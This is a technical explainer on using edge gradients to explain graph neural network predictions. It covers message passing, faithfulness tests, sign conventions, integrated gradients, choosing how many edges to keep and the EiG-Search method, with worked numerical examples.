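# Edge gradients as explanations of graph neural network predictions, and how faithful they are

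## Graph neural networks and what a faithful explanation is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the edges. Other GNNs predict the topic of a scientific paper from its text and citations. Like most neural networks, GNNs don't explain their predictions, and researchers have developed many methods for explaining them afterwards. With graphs, the explanation is usually an explanatory subgraph, a few of the input's edges that, according to the method, account for the prediction.

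One of the simplest methods takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each edge's weight (the edge gradient), ranks the edges by it and shows the top few. It needs little computation and is easy to code. Experiments conflict on whether the model relies on these edges, in good part because researchers measure reliance in different ways.

### Message passing

A graph with nodes a, b, c and d might have three edges, a–b, a–c and c–d. Its adjacency matrix A is a table with a row and a column for every node. The entry A_ij is 1 if there is an edge from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise.

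| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric because these edges have no direction. GNN software processes an undirected edge as two arcs, one each way, so this graph has three edges and six arcs. Every node also has features, a list of numbers that might describe an atom's element and charge or the words in a paper's abstract. In this example each node has only one number, to keep the arithmetic short: a = 1, b = 2, c = 5, d = 10.

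A GNN computes in layers, or rounds, of message passing. In the simplest version, each node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' old values. For example, a graph might have edges a–b, a–c and c–d, with starting values of 1 for a, 2 for b, 5 for c and 10 for d. After one round, a has 2 + 5 = 7, b has 1, c has 1 + 10 = 11 and d has 5. After the second, a has 1 + 11 = 12. That 12 includes d's starting value of 10, even though d has no edge to a, because the value went to c in the first round and from c to a in the second. Each layer extends the reach by one step. A three-layer GNN therefore computes a node's value using only what lies within three steps of it, and edges farther away cannot affect the result.

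Real networks add learned parts. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write a layer in a general form that, for models that sum their messages, comes to

h_v (new) = φ( h_v , Σ_u c_uv · ψ(h_u, h_v) )

Here h_v is the list of numbers at node v, and the sum runs over its neighbours u. The function ψ turns a neighbour's numbers into a message, the coefficient c_uv scales that message, and φ combines the sum of the scaled messages with h_v. Training fits the weights inside ψ and φ.

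Three architectures recur in the experiments, and the difference that matters here is how they set c_uv. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sets every coefficient to 1, so the neighbours of a contribute a plain sum of 7, as before. The graph convolutional network (GCN) uses c_uv = 1/√(d_u · d_v), where d is a node's number of edges plus one. The extra one counts a self-loop, an artificial edge from a node to itself that adds its own value to the sum. GCN therefore gives less weight to a message between two nodes with many edges than to one between two nodes with few. In the example, d_a = 3, d_b = 2 and d_c = 3, so node a gets 1/3 ≈ 0.33 from itself, 2/√6 ≈ 0.82 from b and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 from c, for a total of 2.82.

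The graph attention network (GAT) learns its coefficients. A small scoring function takes the features of both nodes, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 over the neighbourhood. If the scores for b and c were 0 and 2, the coefficients would be 0.12 and 0.88, and node a would receive 0.12 · 2 + 0.88 · 5 ≈ 4.64 from the two neighbours. GATv2 is a later variant with a different scoring function.

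In GCN and GAT, but not in GIN, the coefficient on the message from c depends on whether the edge a–b exists. This difference matters a good deal when people test explanations by deleting edges.

### From node values to a prediction

In node classification, the model labels individual nodes. Cora, a standard dataset, is a network of papers linked by citations, and the model predicts each paper's field from the final numbers at that paper's node. In graph classification, the model gives the whole graph a single label. MUTAG, another standard dataset, consists of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. To label a molecule, the model averages or adds up the final numbers of all its nodes, a step called pooling, and passes the result to a last classifying layer. The candidate edges for explaining a node's label all lie near that node, whereas every edge in the graph is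 a candidate for explaining a graph's label.

The network outputs one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k). With two classes and a single logit, it reduces to the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At extreme logits, the probability changes little. A logit that falls from 2 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, while a fall from 8 to 6 lowers it from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Deleting an edge can therefore lower the logit by two in both cases, yet look decisive in the first and negligible in the second when measured by probability. Di Mauro and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities can change which of two edge rankings scores better.

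### How saliency maps reached graphs

The use of gradients as explanations began with image classifiers. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman differentiated a class's score with respect to each pixel of the input image. A large derivative means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Plotting the derivatives gives a heat map called a saliency map. Computing them takes a single backward pass through the network, using backpropagation as in training.

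Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, brought the idea to GNNs in 2019. An image is a graph in the shape of a grid, with pixel values as node features, so the natural translation was to differentiate with respect to node features. For each node n they took the gradient of the class logit y_c with respect to the feature vector X_n, set the negative entries to zero and measured the length of what was left:

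score(n) = ‖ReLU(∂y_c / ∂X_n)‖

In a comparison of explanation methods on scene graphs and molecules, accuracy fell most when the nodes marked by the gradient were blanked out. But the gradient marked almost the same nodes whichever class was being explained. On a 0-to-100 measure of how much the maps for two classes differ, it scored below 1 on all five tasks, while Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's last-layer features, scored at least 99.99.

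Node scores do not identify which edges matter. Federico Baldassarre and Hossein Azizpour tried squared gradients on GNNs in the same year, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, describe that version as applicable to nodes, edges or node features. Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, write a GCN layer as σ(Ã X Θ), where Ã is the adjacency matrix after adding self-loops and normalising by degree, X holds the node features, Θ holds the learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Because the adjacency matrix is a factor in this formula, one can treat it as an input and differentiate with respect to its entries, as He and Mishne (2025) do in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*.

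### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relies on for its prediction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, require it to be consistent with the behaviour of the underlying model. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe a faithful explanation as one that gives an accurate picture of the network's reasoning process. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people regard as the right reason, such as a group of atoms that chemists have annotated.

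The two come apart as soon as a model is right for a bad reason. Chemists know that nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) can make a molecule mutagenic. Suppose that, through some accident in how the training set came together, nearly every mutagenic molecule in it also has a carbon–chlorine bond, and that a GNN latched on to the bond. Its logit for "mutagenic" might then behave like this:

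z = 3 · (chlorine bond present) + 0.2 · (nitro group present) − 1

For a molecule with both a chlorine bond and a nitro group, z is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. Removing the chlorine bond lowers the probability to 0.31, while removing the nitro group lowers it only to 0.88. A faithful explanation therefore has to show the chlorine bond, even though it is spurious as chemistry. A chemist will find that explanation absurd, and that makes it useful, because it shows that the model will fail to flag a nitro compound that has no chlorine. An explanation that showed the nitro group instead would look right and match the chemists' annotations perfectly, but it would hide this fault.

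Researchers still compare explanations with annotations, mostly in synthetic datasets where they plant a motif, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, and let it determine the label. Yuan and colleagues call such motifs reasonable approximations of the ground truth, but concede that a trained GNN may not make its predictions in the expected way. If the GNN does use the motif, plausibility and faithfulness coincide. High accuracy is weak evidence that it does, because a model that relies on an accidental correlation would also do well on any test set with the same correlation.

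Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) make a related objection in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that an explanation can score well on the usual faithfulness measures and still miss the true cause of the label. That is a shortcoming for someone who wants to learn chemistry from the model, but an explanation of what the model does should still point to the chlorine bond, even though the model is wrong to rely on it.

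### The deletion test and the retention test

Nobody can read off directly what a GNN relies on, so researchers change the graph and watch the output. Let G be the full graph, S the explanatory subgraph, and p the probability of the class that the model predicted on G. The two standard tests are

deletion score = p(G) − p(G without S)

retention score = p(G) − p(S alone)

with an average over many test graphs. In the deletion test a larger fall counts as better, since removing what the model relies on should hurt. In the retention test a smaller change counts as better, since what the model relies on should suffice by itself. On the molecule above, with each candidate explanation in turn as S:

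| Explanation | Deletion score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine bond | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Nitro group | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The chlorine bond scores better on both tests, as it should. A coarser version counts only how often the predicted class changes. Pope and colleagues used an early form of it in 2019, which they called fidelity, and measured the drop in accuracy after blanking out the marked nodes.

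Retention scores can be negative. Yuan and colleagues report an average of −0.11 for SubgraphX, a method that searches for connected subgraphs, on a dataset of tweets in graph form. This means that, on average, the model was more confident when given only the subgraph than when given the whole graph. They treat lower scores as better throughout, which fits poorly with the idea that the output should stay the same. The formulas in *GInX-Eval* (2023), a paper on evaluating GNN explanations, avoid this problem by using absolute differences.

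The deletion test measures whether S is necessary, and the retention test measures whether it is sufficient. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever it finds at least one nitro group, and a molecule has two. An explanation that consists of one group gets a perfect retention score, because one is enough for the prediction, but a deletion score of zero, because the other group remains. The scores are reversed when a model needs two bonds at once and the explanation contains only one, because deleting that bond changes the prediction and keeping it alone does not preserve the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a faithful explanation as one that contains all and only the responsible elements. It combines the degrees of sufficiency and necessity by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

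The size of an explanation also affects its scores. As *Zorro* (2021) points out, using the complete input as the explanation earns the maximum deletion score. It also earns a retention score of zero, since the input is unchanged. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods at equal sparsity, which is the share of the input that the explanation leaves out.

Faithfulness scores need careful interpretation even when explanation size is controlled. Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* studies networks that output an explanatory subgraph with each prediction. It shows that this subgraph can be unrelated to how the network infers the label, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

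Notation also varies between papers. Yuan and colleagues write Fidelity+ for the deletion test and Fidelity− for the retention test, and many papers follow them. Zhang and colleagues swap the two formulas in their appendix. The appendix of *GInX-Eval* puts the heading "Remove" over the formulas that keep only the explanation, and "Keep" over those that remove it. A second survey with the same main title as Yuan's, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), uses "Fidelity" for the deletion test and "Inverse Fidelity" for a retention test on accuracy. Because columns with the same heading in two papers may hold opposite quantities, this report uses the names deletion test and retention test from here on.

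Both tests also feed the model graphs unlike any it saw in training, such as a molecule with a fifth of its bonds missing or a few bonds with no molecule around them. This distribution shift can change the output by itself. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes that a poor score may therefore reflect the model's limited generalisation rather than the quality of the explanation. That paper relies mainly on agreement with human annotations instead, and an explanation that picked out the nitro group would have scored well by that measure.

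## Computing edge gradients and choosing the top N edges

An unweighted graph has no numbers on its edges to differentiate, so researchers add them. They give every edge a weight of 1 and multiply the edge's messages by it. Multiplying by 1 leaves the prediction as it was, but the output is now a function of the weights. He and Mishne define the edge gradient of the edge from i to j as

GRAD(i, j) = ∂Φ / ∂ω_ij, taken where every weight equals 1

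where Φ is the model's output and ω_ij is the weight on that edge. The whole procedure is short:

1. Attach a weight of 1 to every arc.
2. Run the trained model on the graph.
3. Choose one number from the output, such as the logit of the predicted class.
4. Backpropagate from that number to the weights.
5. Add together the derivatives of the two arcs that make up each undirected edge.
6. Sort the edges by the result.
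7. Keep the first N edges, along with the nodes at their ends.

One forward and one backward pass compute the scores of all edges. Here, each edge has a single weight shared by all layers, though some methods use a separate weight for each layer. In GCN and GAT, the scores also depend on whether the weight is applied before or after the model computes its normalization or attention coefficients.

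Edge saliency is sometimes computed from node gradients rather than edge gradients. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) differentiates with respect to the node features and scores each edge by combining the scores of its two endpoints. An edge between two important atoms then ranks high even if the model doesn't use the message between them.

### Which number to differentiate

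Researchers have differentiated at least four quantities: the logit of a class, its probability, the training loss, and the margin. The margin, which Di Mauro and colleagues report alongside the logit and the probability, is the class's logit minus a combined score for all the other classes:

m = z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} e^(z_k)

For a plain gradient, three of the four lead to the same ranking. The probability of class c is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the usual loss is −log p_c, so the chain rule gives

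∂p_c/∂ω = p_c (1 − p_c) · ∂m/∂ω

∂(−log p_c)/∂ω = −(1 − p_c) · ∂m/∂ω

The factors in front of ∂m/∂ω are the same for every edge, so they scale the scores without changing their order, except that the factor for the loss is negative and reverses it. Ranking edges by the gradient of the loss without correcting the sign therefore puts the strongest evidence against the class at the top.

When a model has a logit for each class, the gradient of the predicted class's logit ignores the other classes, unlike the gradient of the margin or the probability. Suppose there are two classes, and raising the weight of edge e increases the predicted class's logit at a rate of 2 and the other class's logit at a rate of 3. Raising the weight of edge f increases the predicted class's logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the other unchanged. Ranking by the logit's gradient puts e first. The margin here is the difference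 between the two logits, so its gradient is −1 for e and 1 for f, which puts f first. Most people who ask why a model chose a class probably mean why it chose that class rather than the others, which favours the margin or the probability.

Whether gradients are taken of the probability or the margin matters when edge scores are compared with a fixed threshold or averaged over many graphs. The probability changes little at extreme logits, so an edge with the same effect on the margin gets a probability score about 300 times lower at a margin of 8 than at a margin of 2.

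The gradient also depends on the class whose score is differentiated. Di Mauro and colleagues use the class the model predicts on the intact graph and keep that class after removing edges. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, differentiate the score of the correct class before the softmax. These classes differ only when the model is wrong, which is often when an explanation is most useful. In those cases, the gradient for the predicted class points to the edges behind the mistake, while the other points to evidence for the correct class that was outweighed.

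### Arcs and absent edges

The two arcs of an undirected edge usually have different gradients. Take again the four-node graph with edges a–b, a–c and c–d, where a starts at 1 and d at 10, and two rounds of summing leave a with 12. Written with a weight ω_uv on the arc from u to v, that output is

Φ = ω_ab · ω_ba · 1 + ω_ac · ω_ca · 1 + ω_dc · ω_ca · 10

In the first two terms, a's own value travels to a neighbour and back. In the third, d's value reaches a through c. Differentiating and then setting all weights to 1 gives a gradient of 11 for the arc from c to a and 10 for the arc from d to c. The arc from c to d gets 0 because nothing it carries reaches a in time. The other three arcs get 1 each.

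Adding the arcs in pairs gives 12 for a–c, 10 for c–d and 2 for a–b. Addition is the natural choice because, if both arcs shared a single weight, its derivative would be this sum by the chain rule. Averaging gives the same ranking, but adding absolute values can change it. Arcs with gradients of 3 and −3 would then give an edge a score of 6, although removing both arcs together changes nothing to first order. Without merging, the top N may contain one direction of a bond and not the other, and a "top 10%" contains twice as many items.

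Merging the scores for an edge's two directions makes sense only if the relation has no direction. In a payment network, for example, money sent from A to B is different from money sent from B to A. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Sun, Li and Dong, 2025) compares GNNs trained on graphs with and without edge directions. On a synthetic dataset where direction matters, GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, recovered the planted links with an AUC (a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.793 without directions and 0.914 with them. On a standard undirected benchmark, the figures were 0.925 and 0.926. Removing the directions changed the trained model as well as the explanation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merging scores.

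If the software stores the full adjacency matrix A, backpropagation also computes a derivative for each zero entry, which estimates the effect of adding the missing edge. These derivatives are irrelevant to an explanatory subgraph, which contains only existing edges, and multiplying the derivative matrix elementwise by A sets them to zero.

Attacks on GNNs can use edge gradients to choose which edges to change. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule, in which an attacker trying to increase some measure of damage deletes an existing edge if its derivative is negative and adds a missing edge if its derivative is positive. Multiplying the derivative by (1 − 2A_ij), which is −1 for an existing edge and 1 for a missing one, gives a positive score in both cases.

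Storing the full adjacency matrix takes a lot of memory. StellarGraph's *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for a Python library, computes edge scores on Cora, which has 2,708 papers and so a matrix of 7.3 million entries. Only 210 of those entries have nonzero scores for the paper it explains. Sparse storage lists only the edges that exist, so it yields no derivatives for missing edges. An explanation doesn't need those derivatives, but *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) gives their absence as the reason why GradArgmax, an attack that picks the edges with the largest gradients, can only delete edges.

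### Signed value, absolute value or positive part

Suppose that a node sums messages of 3, 1 and −2 from its neighbours a, b and c, and that the sum is the output. The output is 2. With weights it is 3ω_a + 1ω_b − 2ω_c, so the edge gradients are 3, 1 and −2, the messages themselves. The top two edges depend on the treatment of the minus sign:

| Ranking rule | Top two edges | Output with only these edges | Output after deleting them |
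|---|---|---|---|
| Signed value | a, b | 4 | −2 |
| Absolute value | a, c | 1 | 1 |
| Positive part | a, b | 4 | −2 |

The signed ranking selects the edges that push the output up. It does better on the deletion test, where the output falls by 4 against 1 for the absolute ranking. The result of the retention test depends on whether the differences keep their sign. If they do, the signed ranking does better, with −2 against 1. If only their size counts, the absolute ranking does better, because its retained edges give an output of 1, which is closer to the full graph's 2 than the signed ranking's 4 is. Neither ranking is wrong, because the edge from c has a large effect on the output, and whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether the reader wants only the evidence for the class or all the evidence that affected the output.

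Published methods treat the sign of the gradient differently. Di Mauro and colleagues sort by signed value. GradArgmax uses magnitude, which is odd for an attack, since the attacker should keep an edge with a large gradient of the wrong sign. Li and Saúde replace negative gradients with 0 and divide by the largest score. Dividing doesn't affect the ranking, but the zeros matter if N is larger than the number of edges with positive gradients, because the remaining places go to edges tied at 0. In the example above, N = 3 would still include the edge from c. He and Mishne use a baseline they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small cutoff and 0 otherwise. It doesn't rank the chosen edges, so it can't pick the top three of ten chosen edges.

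The StellarGraph tutorial shows how easily code can get a sign convention wrong. It plots positive links in red and negative ones in blue, which avoids the choice. But to print its "top 10 most important links", the code sorts the scores from highest to lowest and takes the last ten, so the list holds the links with the lowest scores, which count most against the predicted class.

### What the gradient says about deleting an edge

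The tests of faithfulness delete whole edges, while a derivative describes a tiny change in a weight. The link between them is the first-order Taylor approximation. Lowering one weight from 1 to 0 is a step of −1, so

Φ(G without e) ≈ Φ(G) − 1 · ∂Φ/∂ω_e

and after rearranging

Φ(G) − Φ(G without e) ≈ ∂Φ/∂ω_e

The left side is the edge's occlusion score, the change in output when only that edge is removed. The edge gradient is thus an estimate of this score. Computing the score exactly takes an extra run of the model for each edge.

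In the three-neighbour example the estimate is exact. Deleting the edge from c raises the output from 2 to 4, so the formula gives 2 − 4 = −2, which equals the edge's gradient. The estimate is exact whenever the output is a linear function of the edge's weight. He and Mishne point out that edge gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients all agree for a one-layer linear GNN.

With more layers, the gradient no longer matches the effect of deleting the edge, even if every layer is linear, because the same edge carries messages in more than one layer and its weight gets multiplied by itself. In the four-node graph, the edge a–b contributes ω², which falls from 1 to 0 on deletion but has a slope of 2 at ω = 1, so the gradient is twice the true effect.

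Edge gradients can be even less faithful when the network has nonlinear layers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Suppose a message of 2 arrives over an edge with weight ω, and the network computes f(2ω). The output is 1 with the edge and 0 without it, so the prediction depends entirely on the edge, but the edge gradient is 0 because f(2ω) is flat at ω = 1. This problem is called saturation. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, argue that it is worse for adjacency matrices, where the gradient may be very large but only over a very small interval, and conclude that gradient methods don't suit graphs.

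He and Mishne trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets, then counted how many edge gradients changed sign as they lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Only a small percentage changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. A sign change doesn't prove that the gradient at 1 is a poor measure of the edge's effect, since the gradient may flip only near 0 and barely affect the total change in the prediction. Still, the result is a reason to trust plain edge gradients less for graph classification than for node classification.

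### Integrated gradients

If the slope at one point can mislead, an average over many points ought to be safer. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name integrated gradients. For an input x and a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, the score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For edges the usual baseline is a weight of 0 everywhere. The factor in front is then 1 − 0 = 1, which leaves the form that *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) uses on graphs of tumour tissue:

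IG_e = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂ω_e (all weights equal to α) dα

In practice, one sets all the weights to each of a series of values between 0 and 1, computes the edge gradients at each value, and averages the gradients. For the saturated edge above, the slope is 2 up to ω = 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 1, which is the correct effect.

The scores add up to the output of the full graph minus the output of the graph without edges, a property called completeness. The reason is simple. As α grows, all weights grow at the same rate, so the slope of the output along the path is the sum of all the edge gradients at that point, and integrating a slope gives the total change. Plain gradients and occlusion scores don't add up in this way. In the four-node graph, with all weights at α, the output is 12α² and the merged edge gradients are 12α, 10α and 2α. Their averages are 6, 5 and 1:

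| Edge | Edge gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–c | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| c–d | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| a–b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 24 | 22 | 12 |

All three methods rank the edges in the same order here, but only the integrated gradients sum to the actual output, 12. Occlusion counts d's contribution of 10 twice because it passes through two edges.

Completeness is mostly useful for checking the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues say their method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, and the StellarGraph tutorial uses 50. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, increase the number for nodes that the model classifies by a narrow margin, until the results settle. Di Mauro and colleagues choose it on validation graphs by comparing the sum of the scores with the change it should equal. They also point out that a correct sum doesn't show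 that any single score, or the order of the scores, is correct. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 4 would pass the same check on the graph above.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) raises two further problems. First, setting every edge weight to 0 changes the node degrees, and a model that has learned to use degrees may behave strangely as a result. Second, integrated gradients underrate long paths. If a value has to cross k edges, its contribution at weight α is multiplied by α^k, and averaging over α gives each edge 1/k of the total. For example, a value of 10 that crosses four edges gives each of them 2.5. A message of 3 from a direct neighbour gives its edge the full 3, so that edge outranks the other four, although cutting any one of them would lower the output by 10.

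Wu and colleagues extend the method to edges that don't exist. For these edges they start from a matrix of ones, reasoning that the baseline for adding an edge should be a graph that contains it. Their aim is again to attack the model, and they report that plain gradients can fail badly on missing edges. The simplest case is a ReLU unit with an input of exactly 0, where the gradient is 0 but the output rises by 1 if the input does.

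For each edge, Liu and colleagues move its weight from 0 to 1, hold the other weights fixed, and average the gradient with respect to that weight along the way. They object that earlier attacks took the gradient at the edge's current value and treated it as constant over the whole step. But because only one weight changes, the average equals the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This difference is the occlusion score, which can be computed exactly with two runs of the model.

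The StellarGraph tutorial compares integrated gradients with occlusion for one node, a paper in Cora whose predicted field has a probability of 0.57 under a two-layer GCN. It deletes the links around that paper one by one, plots the resulting changes in the prediction next to the integrated gradients, and describes the two plots as "quite consistent". The tutorial judges this by eye and reports no correlation.

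### Choosing N

The ranking doesn't determine how many edges to keep. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number, which works well on synthetic data, where a planted house of five nodes always has six edges. For real graphs, keeping a fixed share of the edges is more common, because ten edges may be nearly all of one molecule and a small part of another.

Choosing a fixed share of edges can fail even on molecules of about the same size. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, give the example of a model that detects nitro groups. Nitrobenzene has one such group, and two of its 14 bonds, counting those to hydrogen, join nitrogen to oxygen. p-Dinitrobenzene has two groups, and four of its 16 bonds join nitrogen to oxygen. A share that picks exactly two bonds in the first molecule picks at most three in the second, so it leaves out part of the evidence.

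A threshold on the score lets the number of edges kept vary. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* scales the integrated gradients to lie between −1 and 1, takes absolute values and keeps the edges above a cutoff, with candidate cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9. On the messages 3, 1 and −2, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps edges a and c, and a cutoff of 0.3 keeps all three. When scores are scaled by the largest one, a single very strong edge pushes the others below the cutoff, even if they matter as much as they would in another graph. A cutoff on the raw scores avoids this, but the right value depends on the units of the output. GNNExplainer also ends with a threshold, on its learned mask.

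Choosing the top N edges also requires a rule for ties. The two oxygens in a nitro group often have identical surroundings, so their bonds get identical scores. If the cutoff falls between them, the choice of which bond to keep has nothing to do with the model. Di Mauro and colleagues broke ties by the arc's position in the list, and repeated their analysis with 20 random orders to check that the order did not affect their conclusions.

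The top N edges may also not form a connected subgraph. Li and Saúde consider this a problem when explaining a single node, since the selected edges may not touch that node, so they add a term to their version of GNNExplainer that favours including at least one of its edges. Lu and colleagues consider it a strength, because when the right explanation is two nitro groups at opposite ends of a ring, no connected subgraph can show both without including part of the ring. Both views are reasonable, since information can reach a node only through its own edges, whereas a model that pools over a whole molecule can use evidence from anywhere in it.

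Di Mauro and colleagues evaluate a ranking without picking a single N. They delete the top 10%, 20%, and so on up to 50% of the arcs, and take the area under the resulting curve. This is a fair way to compare rankings, but someone who wants to see an explanation still has to pick one N to get a subgraph.

### EiG-Search

Lu and colleagues let the model settle the size for each graph. Their method, EiG-Search, first scores the edges and then tries every cut of the ranking. The score of a set of edges E_t for class c is

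s(E_t) = (φ(G) − φ(G with E_t at its baseline weight)) / |A − A_t|

where φ is the model's probability for class c, and the denominator is the distance between the original adjacency matrix A and the altered one, A_t. They call this a linear gradient, because it is the slope of a straight line between two outputs, and a straight line can't saturate. For an undirected edge, E_t contains both arcs.

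Despite its name, the score involves no differentiation. He and Mishne prove that for a single edge in an unweighted graph, with a baseline weight of 0, the score equals occlusion. The numerator is the output with the edge minus the output without it, and the denominator is 1 because one entry of the adjacency matrix changes by 1. This holds for any GNN. Treating both directions of an edge together increases the denominator by the same amount for every edge, so the ranking is the same as for occlusion on whole edges.

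The second stage sorts the edges from highest to lowest and takes the first two, the first three and so on. For each of these prefixes S it computes the deletion score minus the retention score, and it returns the prefix with the highest result. The output on the full graph cancels in that subtraction:

(φ(G) − φ(G without S)) − (φ(G) − φ(S)) = φ(S) − φ(G without S)

The search therefore looks for the N that maximizes the kept edges' support for the class minus the discarded edges' support. On the messages 3, 1 and −2, using the raw output in place of a probability, the first edge alone gives 3 − (−1) = 4, the first two give 4 − (−2) = 6, and all three give 2 − 0 = 2. The best N is 2, and the subgraph is {a, b}. Adding more edges lowers the difference, which is also why a bigger explanation doesn't always get a better deletion score. Lu and colleagues note that in the nitro example, deleting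 the carbon ring as well could remove evidence for the other class and raise the probability of the class being explained again.

For a graph with E edges, EiG-Search runs the model about E times to rank the edges and about 2E times to score the prefixes of that ranking (the top edge, the top two, and so on). An edge gradient needs only a forward and a backward pass. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules with about 31 bonds each, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 1.44 seconds and SubgraphX 420 seconds. Lu and colleagues describe the running time as linear, and the number of runs is, but each run also takes longer on a larger graph.

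The search tests only sets made up of the top-ranked edges in a single ranking, which are a tiny fraction of the possible subgraphs. Occlusion scores each edge with all the others in place, so it can miss edges that can substitute for each other.

Lu and colleagues tested the two stages separately by adding the same search to other methods, including integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and gradients on node features. Every method improved, but EiG-Search still did better on all three combinations of model and dataset tested. Integrated gradients did slightly worse than the node gradients. They suggest that a poor choice of path hurts integrated gradients, as does scoring the two arcs of an edge separately. They didn't include plain edge gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how much of EiG-Search's advantage comes from occlusion and how much from scoring edges instead of nodes.

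These comparisons scored each method by its deletion score minus its retention score, the same quantity that the search over N maximises for each graph. High scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. Running the search for every method makes the comparison between them fairer, but their absolute scores still aren't comparable with those of methods that fix N beforehand.

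## Finding planted motifs in synthetic graphs

Much of the poor reputation of edge gradients comes from the 2019 GNNExplainer paper. In it, Ying and colleagues argued that gradients don't suit graphs, proposed a learned mask over the edges instead, and built synthetic graphs on which the mask scored higher. Other researchers reused the argument and the graphs, so both are worth checking.

### The argument against gradients

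Ying and colleagues argue in part that saturation is worse for adjacency matrices than for other inputs. As a made-up illustration, suppose the output depends on an edge's weight as σ(20(ω − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid. The output is nearly 1 when ω = 1 and nearly 0 when ω = 0, so the prediction depends entirely on the edge. But almost all of the change happens close to ω = 0.5, where the slope reaches 5. At ω = 1, where the edge gradient is taken, the slope is 0.0009.

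When a GNN is trained on unweighted graphs, every edge is either present or absent, so training does nothing to prevent a jump like this between the two. The sign changes that He and Mishne counted suggest that whether real GNNs have such jumps depends on the task. GNNExplainer can be affected too, since it runs the model at fractional edge weights and follows the gradients there.

Ying and colleagues also argue that edges can matter jointly. An edge may be important only because another path exists that closes a cycle with it, in which case no sum of separate contributions can describe what the two do together. Two toy outputs help to show when this is a problem. In the first, the model needs at least one of the edges a and b:

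Φ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ω_a − ω_b)

In the second, it needs both:

Φ = ReLU(ω_a + ω_b − 1)

Both outputs are 1 on the full graph and 0 with neither edge.

| | Edge gradient, each edge | Fall after deleting one edge | Fall after deleting both | Integrated gradient, each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both edges are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gradient fails when either of two edges is enough for the prediction. The two weights add up to 2 and the output stays flat until their sum falls below 1, so both edges get a score of 0 and rank below any edge with a slight positive effect. Occlusion fails in the same way, and so does EiG-Search, which ranks edges by occlusion. Integrated gradients do better because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second.

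When both edges are necessary, as in the cycle example, their gradients add up to 2, although deleting both edges lowers the output by only 1. Ying and colleagues are right that the contributions don't add. But top-N selection uses only the order of the scores, and the gradient correctly ranks both edges first. Selection can fail when N is too small to include the whole group. If a third edge adds 0.6 on its own, the gradients are 1, 1 and 0.6, and with N = 1 the method keeps a or b. Either of them alone gives an output of 0, while the third edge alone would give 0.6.

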